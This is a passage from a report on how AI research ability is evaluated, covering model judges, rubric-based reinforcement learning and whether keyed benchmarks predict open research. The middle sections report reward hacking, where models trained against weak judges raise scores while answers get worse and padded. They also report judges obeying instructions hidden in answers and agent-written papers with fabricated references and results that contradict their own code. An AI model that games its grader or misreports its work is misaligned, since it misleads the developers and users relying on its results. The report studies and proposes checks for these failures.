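The results in ResearchRubrics are less favourable. Sharma and colleagues used macro F1 to measure agreement. F1 is the same as agreement on a single verdict, which was 0.83 for yes and 0.55 for no in the earlier example of two graders marking 100 criteria. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the verdicts, 0.69 in that example, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one.

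The judges' macro F1 against human graders was 0.72 to 0.76 when a criterion was either met or not, but 0.53 to 0.57 when graders could also call it partly met. Some of that drop is expected, because random guessing among equally common verdicts scores 0.50 with two options and 0.33 with three. But agreement was still worse after allowing for this, since the judges covered only about a third of the distance from guessing to perfect agreement with three verdicts, compared with about half with two. The two-verdict figures come from the same grades, with "partly met" counted as "not met", so many of the disagreements were about which of those two verdicts to give.

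Agreement was lower still when judges compared whole research plans. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write such plans. For each of 100 research goals, three machine-learning experts compared its plan with one the model wrote before this training. Three leading models graded the plans under the same guidelines, and the kappa between their majority vote and the experts' consensus was only 0.30. Goel and colleagues consider automated grading noisy for individual plans but useful in aggregate.

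### Whether judges are better at content than quality

These figures might mean that judge models can check what an answer contains but struggle to judge its quality. Rao and Callison-Burch found some support for this when they tested Autorubric. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash graded three AI research systems on 65 questions, using 931 criteria. The two judges disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria about critical analysis, but on 14–15% of those about listing items or going into depth.

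Judges can also be wrong about content. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) compared several judges with the majority vote of three leading models on medical and science rubrics. GPT-5 matched the vote on about 93% of criteria, GPT-4o-mini on 76–83%, and a small Qwen model on 62–68%. Nearly all the Qwen model's errors were criteria that it marked as met and the majority marked as unmet. Weak judges often accepted an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion, or gave credit for something the answer only implied.

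People also disagree about quality, which makes the kappa of 0.30 hard to interpret. In Goel and colleagues' study, all three experts preferred the same plan for only 33 of the 100 goals. If each had independently picked the trained model's plan 70% of the time, as they did on average, all three would have agreed on about 37 (0.7³ + 0.3³ = 0.37). Ties may have lowered the count, but the experts do not seem to have agreed much about individual plans, so no grader could have matched their consensus very closely. Judges are probably more reliable on content than on quality, but part of that difference comes from the questions themselves.

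### When the choice of judge affects the result

In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, both judges ranked the three systems in the same order, but their scores differed a lot. The last column shows scores from the benchmark's original evaluation, which used an older judge.

| System | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 0.692 | 0.810 | 0.693 |
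| OpenAI Deep Research | 0.620 | 0.771 | 0.703 |
| Grok 3 DeepSearch | 0.579 | 0.618 | 0.441 |

The two newer judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, both favoured Gemini Deep Research over OpenAI's system, but its lead was statistically significant under Claude Sonnet 4.5 (p = 0.003) and not under Gemini 3 Flash (p = 0.219). A developer who used only one of them could have been too confident or too cautious about that lead. The older judge put OpenAI's system slightly ahead. Changing the judge also moved the OpenAI system's score by 0.15, about twice the larger of the two newer judges' gaps, so scores from different judges are not comparable.

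### Unstable verdicts on novelty

Judging novelty is harder than checking criteria, because it depends on how an idea compares with earlier work. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026), a study largely from the research institute Ai2, tested how well six OpenAI and Anthropic models judge novelty. According to Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?*, the team took 154 ideas from highly rated conference papers that reviewers had praised as original. They paired each one with an idea that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written after seeing only the name of a research area, and assumed that the human idea was more novel. A professor who checked 30 pairs, mostly ones the strongest model judge had got wrong, chose the human idea every time.

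One prompt told the judge that reviewers at a leading conference had found one of two ideas novel and the other not. Another left out the reviewers and asked which idea was novel. Switching from the first prompt to the second lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 percentage points and changed 55.8% of its verdicts. Mistaken assumptions about which ideas were novel cannot explain the changed verdicts, because two different verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

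The size of the swing should be read with caution, because some verdicts may have changed from a choice to a tie rather than to the opposite idea. Each verdict combined six votes, and Sternlicht and colleagues counted an even split as a tie, which earned no credit. Not every judge's results changed this much. When Claude Opus 4.6 assessed ideas one at a time, its macro F1 stayed between 0.85 and 0.93 on the set that included AI ideas, whichever part of the set-up changed.

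A judge's stability on human ideas did not carry over to AI ideas. On pairs of human ideas, the same change of prompt moved Claude Opus 4.6 by 21 points and GPT-5.4 by only about 7, but GPT-5.4 was much less steady on AI ideas. A team that tested both judges only on human ideas would have picked GPT-5.4 as the steadier one and missed this instability.

Showing judges related papers raised accuracy for only some of them, by at most 16 points. It could also mislead them. One judge correctly rated a combination of two concepts as novel, but rated it not novel after seeing a separate paper on each concept. Two systems built to assess novelty scored 8 to 29 points below the cheapest simple prompt, which cost up to 32 times less.

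Model judges may also be too impressed by ideas from other models. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) found that judges rated model-written research questions as highly novel, while human experts disagreed. But people can react the same way. The Stanford raters found an AI agent's ideas more novel than researchers' ideas.

### What a reviewer misses without the code

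A grader who reads only the finished paper cannot see some failures. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three AI agents write 117 computer-science papers in a set-up called ResearchArena. A reviewing agent from Stanford scored the papers from 0 to 10 based on the text alone. The three agents then reviewed all the papers with access to the code and logs, and the researchers inspected the same material.

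| Agent | Score from the paper alone | Change with code and logs | Papers that contradict their own code or results | Papers with fabricated references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | −0.85 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex | 4.93 | −0.42 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | −0.86 | 77% | 72% |

Claude Code's papers did as well as the average human submission to ICLR 2025 (5.42) when judged on their text alone. But after inspecting the code and logs, Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a leading venue.

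The fall in scores is only a rough measure of how much the code and logs helped, because different reviewers wrote the two sets of reviews, and one group may have been stricter. Codex had the fewest contradictions and the smallest fall, as one would expect if access mattered. But Claude Code's scores fell as much as Kimi Code's, although far fewer of its papers had contradictions. The researchers' own inspection is stronger evidence, because a reported number either matches the logs or does not, and someone who reads only the paper cannot check which.

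The Stanford reviewer was also bad at separating good human-written papers from weaker ones. It scored accepted ICLR papers only 0.25 points higher than rejected ones, compared with 1.52 points for human reviewers. The comparison with humans is partly circular, since those reviewers' scores helped decide which papers got in. But even without that comparison, 0.25 points is small given how widely the scores varied. A random accepted paper would outscore a random rejected one only about 60% of the time.

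### Order, length and self-preference

A judge that inflates every system's score equally can still rank them correctly. Biases that favour some answers over others do the most damage.

A judge with order bias favours whichever of two answers comes first, or whichever comes second. Suppose a judge always picks the first answer when two are close in quality, and half of all comparisons are close. A system whose answers always come first would win all the close comparisons, plus any others in which its answer is better. Evaluators can deal with this by running every comparison in both orders, as Sternlicht and colleagues did.

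Length bias varies between judges. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found it in three of the four judges it examined, and argues that developers should therefore check a judge's particular biases as well as its overall agreement with people. In a test by Rao and Callison-Burch with synthetic chatbot conversations, Gemini 3 Flash caught 70% of the responses labelled too short but only 14% of those labelled too long.

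Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to favour its own answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested eight judges on medical answers and found it in all of them, including judges whose own answers ranked among the weakest. Neither the quality of the answers nor explicit knowledge of which model wrote them explained the effect. According to *Who Judges Matters* (2026), earlier work has also found that judges favour models from the same family, even when they grade with a rubric.

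Self-preference is difficult to measure because a judge that gets a hard question wrong may prefer the same wrong answer no matter who wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answers with how often it prefers equally poor answers from a similar model. For example, if it prefers its own in 40% of cases and the other model's in 35%, the self-preference is 5 percentage points, not 40.

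The survey *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers* notes that language model judges may grade the same answer differently on different runs, and may follow instructions hidden in the answer, such as a request for full marks.

### Grading questions that the judge cannot answer

A judge that can't answer a question itself may not notice when an answer to it is wrong. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites evidence that judges tend to give wrong answers too much credit when they have no reference answer. At the school, a judge that doesn't account for parents' help would probably pass an analysis that overlooks it.

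A reliable reference makes the judge's task much easier. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), two judge models from different companies graded answers to a graduate economics exam, using the verified answer and a worked solution. They agreed on 97.6% of responses, with a kappa of 0.95. The choice of judge therefore hardly mattered there, although both judges could have made the same mistakes.

Studies disagree about whether judges follow a reference answer that is wrong. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with false ones and found that judges often disregarded them and relied on their own knowledge. Changing the prompt did not fix this. But *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) found that judges followed false solutions. Their marks became less accurate, although they still ranked the answers in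 much the same order as human markers. An evaluator therefore cannot assume that a judge will follow the key or that it will detect an error in it.

All these tests use questions with known answers, because otherwise nobody could tell when the judge was wrong. They are only indirect evidence about research questions, whose answers may be unknown to both the judge and the evaluator. A rubric that names parents' help reduces the problem, because the judge then only has to check whether the response mentions it.

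### Training a model on a judge's scores

A judge's mistakes matter more when developers use its scores to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model answers the same prompt several times, a grader scores the answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A program can often grade answers in mathematics and code. Rubric rewards extend the method to open questions by having a judge model score each answer against a rubric.

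A common version of the method compares each answer with the others to the same prompt:

advantage = (score − average score) / standard deviation of scores

Suppose four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so their advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. Training makes the first answer less likely and the last more likely. Adding 0.1 to every score would not change the advantages, but adding 0.1 only to long answers would teach the model to write longer answers.

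Goel and colleagues used rubric rewards to train a Qwen model to write research plans. Other language models extracted thousands of research goals from published papers, along with a ten-item rubric and a reference solution for each. A frozen copy of the model from before this training graded the plans. It was given the rubric and reference solution, which the model in training was not, so its task was easier. Early runs had produced ever longer plans, so Goel and colleagues penalised any plan over 750 words.

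The experts preferred the trained model's plans overall, but not on every measure.

| Question for the experts | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Which plan is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which better meets the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which is sounder? | 72.5% |
| Which would lead to better results? | 73.4% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

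The average rating rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. This is good evidence that rubric rewards can produce plans that experts find more useful, though the plans also became more complicated and nobody carried them out.

Further training would probably have made things worse. The training grader's scores kept rising, but after about 120 steps they began to diverge from those of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4. Goel and colleagues therefore used the version from step 100. The training grader also rated the plans as increasingly efficient in cost and effort, while Claude Sonnet 4 rated them as less and less efficient. The experts' low marks for feasibility suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 was right.

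### Higher scores without better answers

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of a model's apparent progress came from fooling its judge. They trained one model with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they calculated the share of criteria newly marked as met by the judge that all three models on a separate panel rejected.

| Training judge | Medical answers | Science answers |
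|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The panel can make mistakes, but an outside benchmark, HealthBench, showed the same problem. The medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

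A stronger judge cannot make up for what a rubric leaves out. Even with the stronger judge, graders using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while graders without the rubric preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a larger reversal when training a small Qwen model to give medical advice. The model's score on detailed rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physicians' criteria for getting the main decision right, which were not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Its answers became four times as long. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which prohibited burying the referral in text.

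The main cause seems to be that an answer can make up for missing a vital criterion by earning points on easy ones. Before training, the researchers edited the original model's answers to see what the rubrics rewarded. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Shortening the trained model's answers by 42% did not restore the quality of its decisions. Grouping the same criteria, so that an answer earned a group's points only by meeting every criterion in it, recovered about a third of the loss.

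These findings also depend on judge models, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro, not a physician, applied the physicians' criteria. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna both preferred the untrained model's answers on medical questions but the trained model's on writing and dialogue. On science questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1% of comparisons and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90%, so it is unclear whether training helped on those questions.

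*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) also found that a model's scores on some aspects of quality fell as its total rubric score rose. But training on rubrics does not always produce padding. When Rao and Callison-Burch trained a model to follow detailed instructions, its average rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 while its responses became a third shorter. With a second judge, the gain was smaller and not statistically significant.

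### What the remedies achieve

Rao and Callison-Burch tested several common remedies on the synthetic chatbot conversations. The table's first row shows how often each judge matched the reference label when given a few graded examples and the answer options in random order. The other rows show how many percentage points each change raised or lowered that figure.

| Set-up | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4-nano | Llama 3.1 8B |
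|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.4% | 51.0% | 19.4% |
| Without random order | −0.4 | −4.3 | +4.6 |
| Without graded examples | −0.6 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Combining several runs of the same judge | At most +1.1 | −2.0 to −4.1 | +2.1 to +5.4 |

Each figure comes from a single run with 480 verdicts, so many of these differences could be noise. The gaps between the judges are much larger, which suggests that choosing a good judge matters more than any of these adjustments.

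Combining judges can help if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. *GPBam* (2026) cites a study of German law exams in which a panel of three models agreed with expert marks better than its best member did, by up to 0.15 in weighted kappa. But when Rao and Callison-Burch combined their three judges, the panel matched only 57.1% of labels, fewer than Gemini 3 Flash alone. A panel cannot correct a mistake that all its members make, such as overlooking parents' help.

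*Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) tries to improve how a single model judges novelty. It reads signs of the model's assessment from its internal activity during reasoning, then feeds them into the final verdict. The method outperformed strong alternatives by an average of 22.3%.

Other remedies change how developers train on the scores. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* combined grouped criteria with a rule that cancels a group's points for a serious failure, such as delaying urgent care. Its medical model scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, compared with 26.0 after ordinary rubric training and 54.1 for the untrained model. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave credit to individual steps of a mathematical solution instead of the whole answer, and the share of attempts in which the model got stuck correcting itself fell from 48.1% to 26.5%. *Rubric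 Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, which makes any one rubric harder to exploit.

Developers can also watch for problems during training by having a stronger judge from another company grade a sample of answers, as *Rubric Dropout* does every 20 steps. If the two judges' scores diverge, the model may be learning to raise its own judge's scores without writing better answers. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without it. Changes in this gap correlated closely with the panel's scores (0.91 to 0.97).

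Even with these checks, people still need to grade some of the answers. With 400 verdicts, an evaluator could estimate a judge's agreement with experts to within about 4 percentage points, which is enough to reveal a badly unreliable judge but not to tell which of two similar systems is better. The sample has to come from the answers under test, since a judge that does well on human papers may do badly on AI ideas. The evaluator also has to repeat the check during training, because the model may learn new ways to fool the judge.

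## Whether success on checkable tasks predicts success on open ones

Paying people to grade open answers would matter much less if an answer key gave nearly the same information. Suppose the models that score highest on keyed questions also design the best studies and give the soundest explanations. A developer could then run a script over a few thousand keyed questions and treat the result as a measure of both skills. This transfer argument has three premises:

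- Models that score higher on keyed questions also tend to do better on open ones.
- The link is strong enough for the decision at hand, such as choosing between two current models or telling how far a new one has improved.
- The link survives when developers train models to score higher on keyed questions.

Reasonable evidence suggests that models with higher scores on checkable tasks generally score higher on open ones too. The evidence about close comparisons and about training is more limited, and some of it points the other way.

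### Scores that rise together

Newer models tend to be better at almost everything. The Conceptual Reasoning Index combines LMCA and ACCoRD with a third benchmark. Cooper and colleagues plotted the index scores of models that were each their company's most generally capable at release, and the scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, with no sign of levelling off. Models have also been getting too good for keyed tests. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) describes how companies use a benchmark less, or drop it, once their models do well on it.

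Across the seven agents in EurekaBench, average predictive accuracy and average insight have a correlation of about 0.64. With so few agents, the estimate is very uncertain, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.94.

Release date could produce much of this pattern on its own. Newer models are usually trained with more computing power and better data, which can raise both scores even if neither skill helps the other. Release date is then a confounder, like keenness in the school example. Invented scores for six models show how misleading the overall correlation can be.

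| Model | Released | Keyed score | Open score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2024 | 20 | 32 |
| B | 2024 | 25 | 30 |
| C | 2024 | 30 | 28 |
| D | 2026 | 80 | 62 |
| E | 2026 | 85 | 60 |
| F | 2026 | 90 | 58 |

The correlation across all six models is 0.97, but within each year, models with higher keyed scores have lower open scores. The overall correlation might help someone forecast whether 2028 models will be better at open questions. But a laboratory that chose among D, E and F by keyed score would pick the worst of the three at open questions.

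### A keyed test inside the Conceptual Reasoning Index

The index also provides some evidence against transfer, because one of its three parts, DTBench, has an answer key. DTBench consists of multiple-choice questions about decision theory, the study of rational choice. The questions involve situations in which an agent's choice is evidence of what similar agents, such as copies of itself, will do. According to Epoch AI, 407 of the questions have objectively correct answers. Another 130 are about attitudes on which decision theorists disagree, and the index excludes them.

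| Part | What earns a high score | Weight | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rating arguments as experts do | 60% | 85 |
| ACCoRD | Giving answers that are consistent with one another | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench | Matching the answer key | 20% | About 100 |

The ceiling for the whole index is therefore about 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the DTBench questions correctly, but the best score on the index was only 73.6, from Claude Opus 5. If Opus 5 also scored about 98 on DTBench, its weighted average on the other two parts was:

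(73.6 − 0.2 × 98) / 0.8 = 67.5

The ceiling for those two parts together is about 89.

The rankings differ too. Fable 5, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash are their companies' top models on many outside benchmarks, but not on the Conceptual Reasoning Index. Fable 5 complicates the comparison because it refuses to answer some questions. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that it ranked at or near the top when an older Claude model answered the refused prompts, but much lower when testers counted refusals as failures. Refusals probably don't explain its place on the index, because Cooper and colleagues replaced them with answers from Opus 5, the top scorer. DTBench can't explain much of it either, since even a perfect score on DTBench would have put Opus 5 only about half a point ahead on the index.

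### Different skills or different difficulty

These results could mean that answering questions that have an answer key and weighing arguments are different skills, or that DTBench is too easy. Someone could presumably write harder decision theory questions, also with an answer key, on which the same models would score 67.

If the tests differ only in difficulty, models should rank in the same order on both, as long as neither test is so easy or so hard that the scores bunch together. Scores on the harder test should also catch up later with scores on the easier one, as LMCA scores may do within about a year if Cooper and colleagues' extrapolation holds. If the tests measure different skills, some models should do well on very hard questions with answer keys and badly on fairly easy open ones.

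The changes in ranking are only modest evidence that the tasks require different skills. The top score has a margin of error of 2.1 points either way, and two models from the same company may be close enough to swap places by chance.

A program can score ACCoRD, but the best models are still well below its maximum score. Models therefore haven't mastered all the checkable parts of the index.

### Very hard problems with a reliable checker

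Mathematics shows more clearly that a task can be very hard and still checkable. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximation is NP-hard, which roughly means that no efficient method is likely to exist. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the proof comes with a certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In November, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of Lean code.

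| | Agreed checker | No agreed checker |
|---|---|---|
| **Fairly easy** | A grade-school word problem | Planning a study of whether revision helps |
| **Very hard** | The Unique Games Conjecture | Choosing a laboratory's research for the next ten years |

Difficulty can't be the reason open questions have no agreed score. A computer can certify the proof of the conjecture, which specialists had worked on for years. A good undergraduate could plan a sensible study of revision, yet two statisticians might give the same plan quite different marks.

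This contrast doesn't show that models are worse at planning studies than at proving theorems, because the two have no common scale. Models may be good at both. In SnyderBench, graders usually preferred the leading 2026 models' study designs to those of an eminent political economist.

The proof itself is better evidence that a model can write a correct proof without explaining it well. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had long worked on the conjecture, called the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". She found many of its citations irrelevant, and said the paper relied on earlier work without explaining why that work applied. Aaronson wrote the day after the release that people had understood hardly any of the new proofs.

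People who think success carries over to open tasks can cite another of Moshkovitz's remarks, that the proof introduces a completely new kind of code (a way of representing information). Finding it took more than following a known procedure, and that inventiveness might help with open questions too. But a model with a reliable checker can try many ideas and discard those that fail, which is harder to do when planning a study.

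Cooper and colleagues argue that models are typically worse at tasks nobody can verify because current training depends on abundant data and reliable feedback. If they are right, further training on checkable problems could widen the gap between performance on checkable and open tasks, making checkable scores a worse predictor of open-ended performance even as those scores rose.

### What agents do well inside AI companies

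METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found a similar divide in practical work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* drew on a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report*, agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks where progress was easy to verify, as in finding security flaws or making a program faster. They did significantly worse on work that required strategic judgement, stealth or an understanding of an adversary.

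The effort of checking may not be the whole explanation, since hiding from an adversary differs from speeding up a program in many other ways. Some of the evidence for agents' strengths came from public anecdotes, and the assessment is old for this field. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warned in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

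The second condition in METR's account of where agents excel is that they can try many approaches using little time or compute. In Owen and Bye's test, each attempt required a training run, which could help explain why the two models fell so far short of a good human invention even though their success was measured numerically.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) breaks down agents' success on research tasks that the company's own staff gave them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports these estimates of how often agents finished without human help:

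| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate, so the increases don't measure ability alone. The gap in success rates between shorter and longer tasks grew slightly, from 10 points to 11, but the ratio fell from 1.8 to 1.3, so whether agents are catching up on longer tasks depends on which comparison one uses. More broadly, Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that benchmark scores can put models in roughly the right order without showing how much better one is than another.

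Success also ranged by task from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. These rates don't fit a simple divide between checkable and open work, because code is easier to test than most research.

OpenAI's interviews fit the divide between checkable and open tasks better. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers criticised the agents' research judgement. When asked about specific ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people, but they said the company's coding agent had helped generate key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that researchers' advantage in ideas would last.

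### Two research questions from unpublished papers

These comparisons mostly involve different tasks, and often different models. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead observed agents doing the engineering and exercising research judgement on the same project. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when the data given to a certain type of model changes in character. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not look up the answers. The researchers who wrote the papers could judge the results in detail because they had spent months on the same questions.

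Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage, additional computing power for experiments and access to the web. It had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. One of the original paper's authors then reviewed the agent's paper on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The paper on personas scored 2, and the one on changes in data scored 1.

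The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing nearly every technical problem themselves, although the researchers had to work around one software bug. This surprised people who study such systems, since nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The reviewers also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

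The agents went wrong in deciding what to do next. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing from those failures that no method of that kind could work. AI review tools found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

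Two rejections are very weak evidence of how often agents would succeed. If such papers met the standard 30% of the time, two rejections in a row would happen about half the time (0.7² = 0.49). At the usual 5% threshold, two failures rule out only success rates above about 78%. There was also no human comparison. A researcher with six days might have failed too, and leading conferences reject many papers written by people.

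How the agents failed is more informative than the number of rejections. On both projects, an agent that could run demanding experiments chose poor ones and drew conclusions that the experiments didn't support. This shows that success at the engineering doesn't guarantee success at the research. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw most of the same failures, so these are less likely to be a quirk of one model.

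The grading has weaknesses. Each reviewer knew that an AI had written the paper and may have preferred his own approach to the question. Some of the lead researchers were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the study's design and interpretation. But the AI reviewers' complaints overlapped with those of the human reviewers, and Kirgis and colleagues released the reviews so that others could check them.

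*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) gives weaker evidence of the same kind. Agents chose their own questions and completed five papers without research input from people, but AI reviewers rated the papers low on novelty and generality. Nobody had checked those reviewers against human decisions.

### What would show that a score measures the ability it names

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. A test of "research judgement" lacks it if models can score well by recalling papers or writing at length. Kirgis and colleagues disagreed among themselves about whether the agents had lacked creativity, lacked judgement or become fixed on an idea too early. Until researchers can say how these problems differ, they will struggle to show that a test measures one and not another.

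A benchmark with an answer key may still fail to measure the skill it is meant to test. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular coding benchmark, are broken. A script can score those tasks consistently, but the scores may not reflect how well a model codes.

Several kinds of evidence would help to establish that a keyed test measures skill at open research:

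- **Coverage.** The test includes the main parts of the work, such as choosing a question and abandoning a bad approach. CausalVerify, for example, begins only after someone has chosen the question.
- **Agreement with other measures.** Its scores follow expert grades of open research more closely than they follow scores for unrelated skills, such as recalling facts.
- **Prediction among similar models.** Among models released at about the same time, those with higher scores later produce better research.
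- **Resistance to training.** When developers train a model to raise its score, its open research improves as well.

A weak correlation with expert grades would not be enough to reject a test, because unreliable grades hide real links. The standard correction is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test × reliability of grades)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that isn't noise. If it is 0.95 for the keyed test and 0.5 for the expert grades, even two perfectly correlated skills would have an observed correlation of only about 0.69. Evaluators therefore need several graders for each answer. They also need many models, because even with 40 independent models and an observed correlation of 0.6, the 95% interval would run from about 0.35 to 0.77, and models from the same company are not fully independent.

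Correlations across released models also can't show how training on tasks with answer keys affects performance on open ones. To measure that effect, a developer could give one copy of a model extra training on keyed tasks and another copy the same amount of ordinary training. Experts who didn't know which copy was which could then grade both copies' answers to open research questions. If only the scores on keyed tasks rose, the developer would have to keep paying experts to grade open work. The result might depend on the kind of task, so a developer who found that training on proofs improved study design would need to repeat the experiment with code.
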